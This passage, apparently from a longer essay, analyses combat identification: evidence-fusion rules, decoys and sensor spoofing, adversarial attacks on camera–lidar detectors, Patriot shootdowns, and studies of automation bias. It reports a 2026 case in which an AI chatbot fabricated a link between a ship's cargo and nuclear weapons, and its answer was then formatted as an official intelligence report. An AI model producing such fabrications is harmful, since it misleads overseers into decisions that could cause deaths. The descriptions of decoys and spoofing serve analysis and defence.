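Other replies change what happens to the conflict. Yager's rule moves the 0.9999 to the full set, so the answer becomes "don't know". Philippe Smets, a Belgian researcher, kept it separate as a sign that the true answer may not be on the list. Mansell thinks this suits military use and gives three possible reasons for a high "unknown" value: the evidence conflicts, the database lacks this kind of target, or the target is deliberately altering its signature. Each calls for a different response, and the operator cannot tell from the number alone which one applies. Still, an operator who sees a high value knows to investigate, whereas the original rule would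 have given a confident answer and hidden the disagreement.

### One body of evidence, five displays

A commander who has to act eventually needs a probability for each identity, and to produce one, somebody must decide how to divide the mass that the evidence left undivided. Smets split it equally among the members of each set. Sudano (2015), in *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events*, proposes four other rules and compares all five on an invented combat-identification problem. ("Pignistic" comes from the Latin for a bet.)

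The possible identities are friend, neutral, unknown and hostile. "Hostile" has a belief of 0.02 and a plausibility of 0.26. Only a third of the belief mass supports single identities, so the conversion rule has to distribute the other two-thirds among them. The display then shows the operator every identity with a probability above 4.55%.

| How the rule divides the mass | Friend | Neutral | Unknown | Hostile | Identities displayed |
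|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally within each set (Smets) | 39.8% | 34.3% | 15.3% | 10.5% | 4 |
| All of it together, by plausibility | 40.2% | 35.2% | 13.9% | 10.6% | 4 |
| Within each set, by plausibility | 45.4% | 36.1% | 11.8% | 6.7% | 4 |
| Within each set, by belief | 51.8% | 40.5% | 3.0% | 4.7% | 3 |
| Within each set, by the final probabilities themselves | 54.2% | 38.7% | 3.2% | 3.9% | 2 |

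Sudano's four rules therefore leave four, four, three and two identities on the display, and the last rule removes "hostile". If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, engaging makes sense when the probability that the contact is hostile is above about 9%. On the same evidence, a commander who followed either of the first two rows would fire, and one who followed any of the other three would not.

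Sudano favours rules that concentrate the probability, because they remove unlikely identities from the display sooner. His measure of information content rises from 0.09 for Smets's rule to 0.32 for the last one. But it measures how concentrated the probabilities are, not whether they are right. A program that picked an identity at random and gave it 100% would get the maximum score of 1. In Sudano's example, the best-supported aircraft type is an F-16, and a neutral country in the region owns 24 of them. That fits the evidence but doesn't prove that the low figure for "hostile" was correct. Choosing between the rules would require many cases with known answers, as measuring calibration does.

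The table also shows a limit of the theory. An analyst can state ignorance honestly, but somebody must replace that ignorance with an assumption before deciding to fire. A Bayesian would make the assumption at the start, as a base rate that others can see and dispute. In a Dempster–Shafer system, the assumption may be in a conversion formula that the operator has never heard of. A designer could avoid this by also displaying the belief and plausibility, so that the operator sees "hostile: between 2% and 26%".

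### A test on aircraft in 2026

*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, July 2026) applies these ideas to a pilot who has only a few seconds. Its program uses several standard classifiers to judge short stretches of an aircraft's flight from features such as speed, turn rate and radar reflection. It combines the classifiers' answers with one another and then with those from earlier stretches. When the answers conflict, it moves belief to a set of similar aircraft types. Further rules use the likely type and the aircraft's position and movement to label its intent as hostile, non-hostile or suspicious.

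In a case study with eight types of target, the program identified type correctly 88% of the time and intent 93% of the time. No public dataset existed, so the researchers generated their own. These figures show that the method can work on the kind of flight its designers modelled, but a real opponent might deliberately fly differently. The program also requires sensor reports that another system has already matched and synchronised, so the test leaves out the first step of fusion. The overall accuracy of 93% for intent does not separate misses from false alarms.

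The method addresses Zadeh's problem when intent changes over time. Before combining new evidence with old, the program calculates the distance between them on a scale from 0 to 1. If the distance is above a set limit, the program starts again from the new evidence. The fighter and airliner reports in Zadeh's example are 0.99 apart, so any reasonable limit would keep the program from combining them. This helps with an aircraft that flies past peacefully and then turns to attack. But an attacker who knew about the limit might get the program to discard earlier, correct evidence of hostility by behaving like an airliner for long enough to push the distance above it.

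### When a second sensor exposes a decoy

A second sensor helps most when it measures something the opponent has not faked. In the earlier example, the 5 real rocket launchers and 20 wooden copies all look the same to an ordinary camera, so a second ordinary camera with the same view would add almost nothing. Suppose instead that the second sensor is a thermal camera, and that 90% of the real launchers look warm to it because they have driven recently, while 5% of the copies look warm because sunlight or a stove has heated the wood. On average, 4.5 real launchers and 1 copy will look warm, so 82% of the warm objects will be real, compared with 20% of the whole group.

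If the crews then put heaters in half of the copies, 10.5 copies will look warm and only 30% of the warm launchers will be real. A cold launcher is still very probably a copy. Radar would be another check, since wood returns a weak echo, but a corner reflector can fix that cheaply. It consists of three metal plates at right angles, which send a radar pulse back the way it came. For triangular plates with edges of length a and a radar wavelength λ, the apparent size on radar is

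σ = 4πa⁴/(3λ²).

A corner reflector made of three triangular metal plates, with 30-centimetre edges meeting at the corner, has a peak radar cross-section of about 38 square metres at a 3-centimetre wavelength, as much as a metal ball 7 metres across. Inflatech, a Czech company, sells inflatable tanks and launchers that it says imitate the heat and radar echoes of real ones as well as their appearance.

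If a decoy passes the visual, thermal and radar checks, the three reports are no longer independent, because one builder arranged all of them. The builder is the common cause in the earlier calculation. Each extra sensor still makes the decoy harder to build, because the heat has to be in the right place and the echo has to come from the right direction. A convincing copy that also moves, leaves tracks and sends radio messages may cost more than the missile it attracts.

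### Misleading the result through one sensor

The value of a second sensor also depends on how the system resolves disagreements between the two. Suppose two independent sensors each have a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. An opponent can hide a hostile object from one of them, cutting its hit rate to 10%, or build a decoy that fools one of them 90% of the time.

| Object | Called hostile if both sensors must agree | Called hostile if either sensor is enough |
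|---|---|---|
| Hostile, undisguised | 81% | 99% |
| Hostile, hidden from one sensor | 9% | 91% |
| Harmless, ordinary | 1% | 19% |
| Harmless decoy that fools one sensor | 9% | 91% |

Requiring both sensors to agree protects well against decoys, but an attacker then needs to hide from only one sensor. Accepting a detection from either sensor makes hiding much harder, but a decoy then needs to fool only one. Adding a second sensor does not remove the need to set a criterion, and an opponent who knows the system's rule can choose which sensor to attack.

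Many modern systems have no such explicit rule. A neural network merges the data from a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, before it detects anything, and training determines how much each input counts. In research presented in 2024, Zhiyuan Cheng and colleagues used adversarial patches to attack several such detectors for self-driving cars through the camera alone. The detectors performed much worse even though the lidar data were untouched. A sensor that could have corrected the error therefore does not protect the system if the network has learned to rely on the other sensor.

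An attacker can also make false data from one sensor agree with true data from another. A camera shows the direction of a car well but its distance poorly. In 2022 Robert Hallyburton and colleagues showed that false lidar points in line with a real car, but nearer or further away, could get past systems that check the lidar against the camera. The camera shows a car in that direction, so the system accepts the wrong distance. Both pieces of research concern civilian cars, and military systems may check more thoroughly, but the same weakness would matter in them too.

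Combining positions raises a similar difficulty. A standard method weights each measurement by its precision:

fused position = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

If lidar locates a vehicle to within 0.1 metres and satellite navigation to within 1 metre, the satellite position gets a weight of about 1% in the combined estimate, and a false shift of 10 metres moves that estimate by only 0.1 metres. On a road with few landmarks, the lidar's error may grow to 3 metres. The satellite position then gets a weight of 90%, and the same shift moves the estimate by 9 metres. In 2020 Junjie Shen and colleagues designed a spoofing attack that waits for such moments. It succeeded in most of their simulations, which used data recorded on real drives.

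A program can guard against spoofing by comparing the inputs before combining them and raising an alarm if they differ by more than their errors can explain. That should catch a sudden jump of 10 metres. But a spoofer can increase the shift slowly enough to keep each difference within the normal range.

### The Chinese merchant ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military reportedly nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship because of a false intelligence report. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* uses the case to illustrate the risks of combining secret and open data. In its account, an AI system with access to both led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran.

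CNN reported the story exclusively on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which relays it in detail, an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence that US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii had supplied on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the material on board as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called the operation off.

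Other outlets soon repeated the story, sometimes stating details more firmly. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* separates CNN's claims by source. Four people said the military had moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes all three claims to the four people together. AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* says CNN did not specify where the ship was bound, so the words "to Iran" in the later commentary seem to have no basis in CNN's report.

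Half a dozen articles about the incident therefore count as one report in judging whether it happened. CNN's four anonymous sources are better evidence than one would be, but they may have learned of the incident from the same briefing. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment, and CNN could not establish what the cargo really was.

None of these accounts explains how the chatbot went wrong. It may have matched an intercepted message to the wrong ship, misread an entry in the manifest or made up a connection. One of CNN's sources called the error a type of AI "hallucination", a false statement that a model presents as fact, and said others had occurred in the intelligence services. Nobody has suggested that an enemy planted false data, and the open sources may have been accurate. The case therefore does little to support the warning about corrupted data that Homeland Security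 Newswire attaches to it.

This case is much better evidence of the danger of losing track of where a claim came from. Ynetnews points out that military decision-makers are used to treating a report in the official format as reliable. The second use of AI put the chatbot's answer in that format without adding evidence. An officer who received the report could easily have assumed that an analyst had checked the conclusion against the manifest and the intercepted messages, when one chatbot had supplied the conclusion and AI had written it up.

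## Whether a person checking the machine improves the judgement

Shortly before the Chinese merchant ship was due to be boarded, officials looked at the report again and cancelled the boarding. The common compromise in combat identification is to make such a second look routine. A machine proposes an identity, and a person confirms or rejects it before anyone fires.

A person checking a machine can make two opposite errors. Automation bias means following the machine's advice when it is wrong and the person could have known better. Algorithm aversion means rejecting the machine's advice when it is right, or more reliable than the person's own judgement. Governments worry mostly about automation bias. Kahn and colleagues note that by October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed a declaration on military AI under which states should train the people who use or approve such systems, partly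 to reduce this bias.

### What a second judge can add

Suppose a machine and a person each identify 90% of hostile tracks and mistake 10% of other tracks for hostile, with independent errors. If a crew fires only when both say "hostile", the pair would flag 81% of hostile tracks and 1% of the others. With 5 hostile tracks in 100, 81% of the tracks flagged by the pair would be hostile, compared with 32% for either judge alone.

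A stricter criterion would also reduce the machine's false alarms, but it would lose more hits than adding a checker would. Under the textbook model, the machine alone would reach a 1% false-alarm rate only if its hit rate fell to 59%. An independent checker therefore adds sensitivity, which changing the criterion cannot do.

The benefit shrinks quickly if the person tends to approve the machine's false alarms. In every row of the table below, the person approves 90% of the machine's correct alarms, so the pair's hit rate stays at 81%. The last column gives the hit rate of the machine alone when its criterion is set to match the pair's false-alarm rate.

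| Machine's false alarms that the person endorses | False-alarm rate of the pair | Share of the pair's alarms that are right | Hit rate of the machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 81% | 59% |
| 30% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| 46% | 4.6% | 48% | 81% |
| 60% | 6% | 42% | 84% |

A person who endorses 60% of the machine's false alarms removes the other 40%, but the machine could remove as many by itself and catch slightly more hostile tracks. The check helps only if the person endorses fewer than 46% of the false alarms. That limit is higher if the person also defers to the machine on correct alarms, rising to about 66% for someone who approves 95% of them.

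A person may accept a machine's false alarm out of deference, but also because both relied on the same bad information, such as a blurred thermal image or a mistaken briefing. If a disguise fools only one of them, the other's judgement is still useful, but a good decoy may fool both. A person who sees only the tracks the machine has flagged also can't catch the targets it missed.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

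Patriot is an American air defence system whose computer tracks and classifies the objects its radar detects. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado, returning to an air base in Kuwait on 23 March. According to the summary Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its descent fitted the flight profile stored for such missiles. The profile was very broad because it covered missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought it should have covered only those Iraq might have. The battery sent an IFF challenge and received no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed.

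The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their screen showed a missile coming at them, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence without asking a higher headquarters. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They fired, killing the Tornado's two crew members. The inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also found that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited, because its course was about to change.

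A person approved this shot, but almost all of their evidence came from the machine. The computer had already used the missing IFF reply to classify the track, so the missing reply was not independent confirmation. A crew that saw the missile symbol and then became more confident on noticing the missing reply was counting the same evidence twice.

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system reported a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), interference had produced a false track, and a commander ordered the launchers from standby to ready, meaning only to prepare them. But the system was in automatic mode, so once the launchers were ready it fired without a further command. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two accidents as a cascade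 of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in 2005. Patriot had engaged all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, so of the eleven objects it shot at in these incidents, nine were hostile and two were friendly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which gave the batteries millions of opportunities to mistake a friend for an enemy. Two mistakes in a million observations would be a false-alarm rate of 0.0002%, but almost one engagement in five was against a friend.

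The board recommended involving operators more. John Hawley, an army psychologist who studied Patriot crews for many years, warned that this would achieve little unless the operators also received much better training. A crew that watches the computer classify friendly aircraft correctly for weeks has good reason to trust it, and gets no practice at recognising its rare mistakes.

### Random advice from a robot

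The Patriot cases show that a check can fail, but not how often. Experiments give rates, and *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the most alarming ones.

In their first experiment, 135 people played a drone operator. On each of 12 trials they saw eight pictures for 650 milliseconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One of the pictures then came back without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave its opinion, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but its opinions were in fact random, and it disagreed with the participant half the time.

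When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of all trials, but their final answers after a disagreement were right in only 53.8% of cases. If their first answers were equally accurate on the trials with a disagreement, they reversed about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. So they could still tell to some extent when they had been wrong, but not well enough to make up for the bad advice.

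The fall from 72% to 54% covers only the trials in which the participant and the adviser disagreed. On the rest, participants almost always kept their answer, so accuracy over all trials would have fallen to about 63%, which is still a serious loss from consulting an uninformed adviser.

A second experiment with 423 people online gave a similar result. Participants reversed 67.3% of their identifications when the machine disagreed, and their accuracy on those trials was 41.3%, worse than chance. They reversed only slightly more often with a talking humanoid robot (67.9%) than with a machine that displayed its answer in a text box (65.1%), so most of the effect did not depend on a human appearance.

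The symbol was gone by the time the robot spoke, so participants could check its opinion only against their memory. Those who changed their minds had started with an average confidence of 49%, compared with 66% for those who held firm. In the second experiment, they also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Following the robot was reasonable given those beliefs, but the belief that it was better was mistaken. Nothing during the task corrected that belief, because Holbrook and colleagues never told participants whether an answer was right.

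### Cadets, civilians and aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn used a task closer to combat identification. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary's, judging by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person saw ten aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds each, with some features partly or completely hidden. An "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then recommended an identity, and participants could change their answer, though in some rounds they received no advice. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

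Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the algorithm, the chance of switching was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with some knowledge and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The pattern is plausible but weak, since their main statistical model, which leaves out knowledge of AI, explains only about 2% of the variation in switching. Switching also includes cases where a person corrected a wrong answer by taking good advice, so it is not the same as bias.

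Less skilled people also switched more often. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after advice from the algorithm, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. The description of the algorithm's reliability made more difference to the skilled group, who switched about 20% of the time if it had "undergone extensive testing and training" and 16% if it was still in testing. It made little difference to the least skilled.

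In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had been to university. The cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. Both figures are lower than Holbrook's, partly because the studies counted differently.

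The percentages are shares of all the easier trials in which the algorithm gave advice (516 for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians). The advice was right in about half of those trials, so nobody could follow wrong advice in them. Kahn and colleagues also report a rate for only the trials with wrong advice, adjusted for differences between the groups. That rate still includes people whose first answer was wrong and so already matched the algorithm's. The last row below excludes them, assuming that first answers were as accurate as they were during practice (77% for cadets, 52% for civilians).

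| Trials counted | Cadets who switched to the wrong answer | Civilians who switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| All easier trials with the algorithm's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Those in which the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Those in which it contradicted a correct first answer (estimate) | 11% | 35% |

The estimate in the last row is rough, but it is the closest comparison to the 53% of correct answers that Holbrook's participants gave up. It is also the relevant figure for a human check, because a person who recognises a friendly aircraft should keep that judgement when the machine calls it hostile. On this estimate, nine cadets in ten did.

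The figures for algorithm aversion should be treated with more caution. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was much more common than bias in both groups. They counted any failure to switch answers as a rejection, which gives 229 rejections by cadets in roughly 258 trials with correct advice. But cadets usually identified the aircraft correctly unaided, so in most of those 229 trials they must have already given the answer the algorithm then recommended and had nothing to switch. The percentages are therefore a very poor measure of how often anyone distrusted good advice.

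The lower bias among cadets is better supported, and it remained after adjusting for skill in the practice rounds, sex, age, and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains it, but acknowledge that they can't prove this. The surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT was released between them. Cadets were more doubtful than civilians that AI is more accurate than people, but more positive about its benefits.

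Cadets switched almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been thoroughly tested (8.5% against 4.6%), but hardly any more or less often when told it was a person rather than an algorithm, which suggests sound habits. Neither the testing nor the type of adviser made much difference to how often the young civilians switched.

### Strikes that soldiers would not approve

Evidence of aversion comes from Israel, where the armed forces have used programs that recommend targets. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes research he did with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published in July as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). The researchers built a close replica of a real targeting program and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced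 on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog (Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*).

Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the program. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. It disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, and criticises legal scholars for assuming that people will approve whatever a machine recommends without scrutiny.

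This is the largest experiment with military personnel, and it makes the assumption that people rubber-stamp a machine's recommendations hard to maintain as a general rule. But the finding that people approved fewer strikes when a machine recommended them than when an officer did doesn't show how many of the approved targets would have been the right ones. Suppose that half of the recommended targets are mistaken, and that people approve 80% of an officer's recommendations and 70% of a program's. They would be averse to the algorithm by this measure but would still approve far too many targets. The effect of the extra detail is ambiguous for the same reason. It may have helped people to recognise sound recommendations, or it may merely have made every recommendation look more convincing.

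The experiment also could not reproduce the pace of a campaign, which Shereshevsky himself thinks is the greater danger. He compares a human process that finds a hundred targets in a year with a program that produces fifty a day. A team working round the clock would have more than three days for each target in the first case and under half an hour in the second. Press reports in 2024 said that Israeli officers in Gaza had spent as little as 20 seconds on each target suggested by a program called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think that reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of the program reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

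### Searching the seabed with a partner

In the experiments described so far, the advice was either worthless or of unknown quality. Navies face the more ordinary problem of checking a program that is right most of the time. Mine-hunting crews search sonar images of the seabed, and a recognition program draws a box around anything that looks like a mine. Designers usually set the program to mark too many objects rather than too few, because a missed mine can sink a ship.

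Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, gave this task to 70 people from a Canadian university. Half of the images contained a mine. The program had two settings and was right 83% of the time in each. In one, it raised false alarms on 12% of the empty images and missed 22% of the mines. In the other, it raised false alarms on 24% of the empty images and missed 10% of the mines.

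| Who judged | Images judged correctly |
|---|---|
| The program alone | 83% |
| Participants alone, first block | 70% |
| Participants alone, second block | 84% |
| Participants with the program, few false alarms | 81% |
| Participants with the program, many false alarms | 82% |

Once participants had some practice, the pair did no better than either judge alone. If their errors had been independent, and participants had given the boxes the right weight, the textbook model predicts that they would have judged about 90% of the images correctly. The program's help was available and they did not manage to use it. (They were novices and still learning, so the comparison between blocks is not perfectly clean.)

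Knocton and colleagues told half of the participants how often to expect false alarms from the program. Those participants trusted the program more, and their readiness to report a mine stayed about the same whether the program was set to report mines more or less readily. The others reported mines more readily when the program did. The information did not make anyone better at telling mines from rocks.

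The study used as many images with mines as without, which also made the program look more useful than it would at sea. In the setting with many false alarms, 79% of the program's boxes contained a mine. If only one image in a hundred had contained a mine, fewer than 4% of the boxes would have. Operators who keep finding rocks in the boxes start to ignore them, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. When mines are rare, the more likely failure is therefore that operators ignore the program's boxes.

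Fatigue has a less visible effect. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, kept trained American military personnel awake for more than 24 hours and analysed the results of 36 of them. The participants searched sonar images once unaided while fresh, and three times with a program's help as they grew more tired. Their accuracy with the program did not decline, but they trusted it less and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right.

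The design can't establish that the program protected the participants from fatigue, because nobody did the task tired and unaided. The loss of good confidence judgements matters in practice because, as Smith and colleagues explain, commanders use an operator's stated confidence to decide what to send to investigate an object. A tired operator may identify as many mines as a fresh one and still lead a commander to send divers to the wrong places. The tired operator would also be worse at judging when to answer "unknown".

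### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement disappears once we ask what a sensible person should have done. Suppose a person is right with probability p and a machine with probability r, their errors are independent, and friend and enemy are equally likely. When they disagree, the probability that the machine is right is

r(1−p) / [r(1−p) + p(1−r)].

When the person and the robot disagree, the robot is more likely to be right if its accuracy, r, is higher than the person's, p, so the person should side with whichever of the two is more accurate. In Holbrook's first experiment, p was about 0.72 and r was 0.5, which gives a 28% chance that the robot was right when they disagreed. Participants should therefore have ignored it. If the robot had been right 90% of the time, that chance would have been 78%, and participants would have been right to defer as readily as they did. They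 couldn't know which of these two cases they were in.

People estimate p from how sure they feel. The memory task left them very unsure, and they deferred to the machine. In the easier aircraft trials, participants had a guide to the features and could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, and the cadets mostly kept their correct answers. People seem to rely even more on what they see for themselves, since the labels on the filmed encounters had no detectable effect on the Australian officer cadets. Dobos and colleagues, writing for the Australian Army Research Centre, question the common assumption that people will always give a program's output at least some weight.

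They estimate r from what they have heard and seen. A description of thorough testing influenced the cadets at West Point. Holbrook's robot gave a warning that it could be wrong, but without a figure the warning seems to have had little effect. A long run of correct advice can be more dangerous than a bad reputation. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently very accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. The aid that Patriot crews used was also consistently very accurate.

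High stakes affect people differently. The Israeli personnel became more reluctant to rely on the program as the expected harm to civilians grew. Holbrook's participants saw reminders that a mistake could kill children and still followed the robot, though they were less willing to give up an initial judgement of "civilian" than one of "enemy". Both results fit a reluctance to kill on doubtful evidence. But the participants in both studies were in no danger, while the crew that shot down the Tornado believed they were, and a crew that expects to die within a minute may not feel that reluctance.

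In the robot and aircraft experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. People are probably less willing to accept advice once they have committed to an answer. Patriot crews see the computer's symbol first, so they may defer more often than the participants did.

None of the experiments included an opponent who was trying to fool the pair. Holbrook's robot and the aircraft adviser were wrong at random, and the sonar researchers added artificial mines to the images without trying to hide them from a particular judge. A second judge is best at catching random errors. An opponent would look for cases in which the machine is wrong and the person is unsure, such as a drone flying like an airliner at the edge of visual range. If a person resists wrong advice nine times in ten when the aircraft is in plain view, but only half the time when relying on memory or a poor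 picture, the opponent will try to ensure that the person never has a clear view.

### When the pair beats the better judge

In a 2024 civilian study, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, as combat identification does.

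When people were more accurate than the AI, adding the AI tended to improve the results. In one study of bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the AI was more accurate, adding people tended to make the results worse. In a study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when to rely on their own judgement. The hotel reviews are one of the few examples involving real deception, although their writers were trying to fool readers, not a particular program.

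The experiments in the review date from 2020 to 2023. AI systems have since become much more capable, so more tasks will now resemble the hotel reviews than the birds. This weakens the claim that a human check always improves accuracy, but it does not affect the argument that a person should answer for the decision to kill.

In combat identification, nobody knows in advance whether the person or the machine will be the better judge. Suppose a machine is right about 95% of ordinary tracks and 30% of disguised ones, while a person is right about 85% and 80%. The machine is the better judge as long as fewer than about one track in six is disguised, but the opponent decides that share and can change it overnight. Keeping a person in the decision therefore reduces accuracy somewhat when few tracks are disguised, but helps when the machine meets something new. It helps only if the person notices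 that the machine is wrong, and a crew that has spent months approving correct labels may not.

Armed forces could make the check more independent by having the operator judge a track before the machine's label appears, as in the robot and aircraft experiments. The operator and the machine can work at the same time, so this need not delay the decision much, but it requires far more labour. In the example with 100 tracks, a person who checks only the machine's alarms looks at 14, while one who judges every track first looks at all 100. Doing this for only a random sample of tracks would reduce the work. Giving the operator a source that the machine does not use, such as a voice link to the airfield, would probably help more than another view of the same display. The crew that fired on the Tornado had neither the time nor the equipment to consult such a source.

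Whichever arrangement they choose, commanders can measure whether it works. Airports already insert artificial images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to see whether staff notice them. Trainers could similarly plant wrong machine identifications in an exercise and count how many each crew endorses. Such tests need to be fairly long. If a crew endorses 12 of 40 planted false alarms, its measured rate is 30%, but its true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 47%, and a check by someone who endorses more than 46% may be worse than no check.
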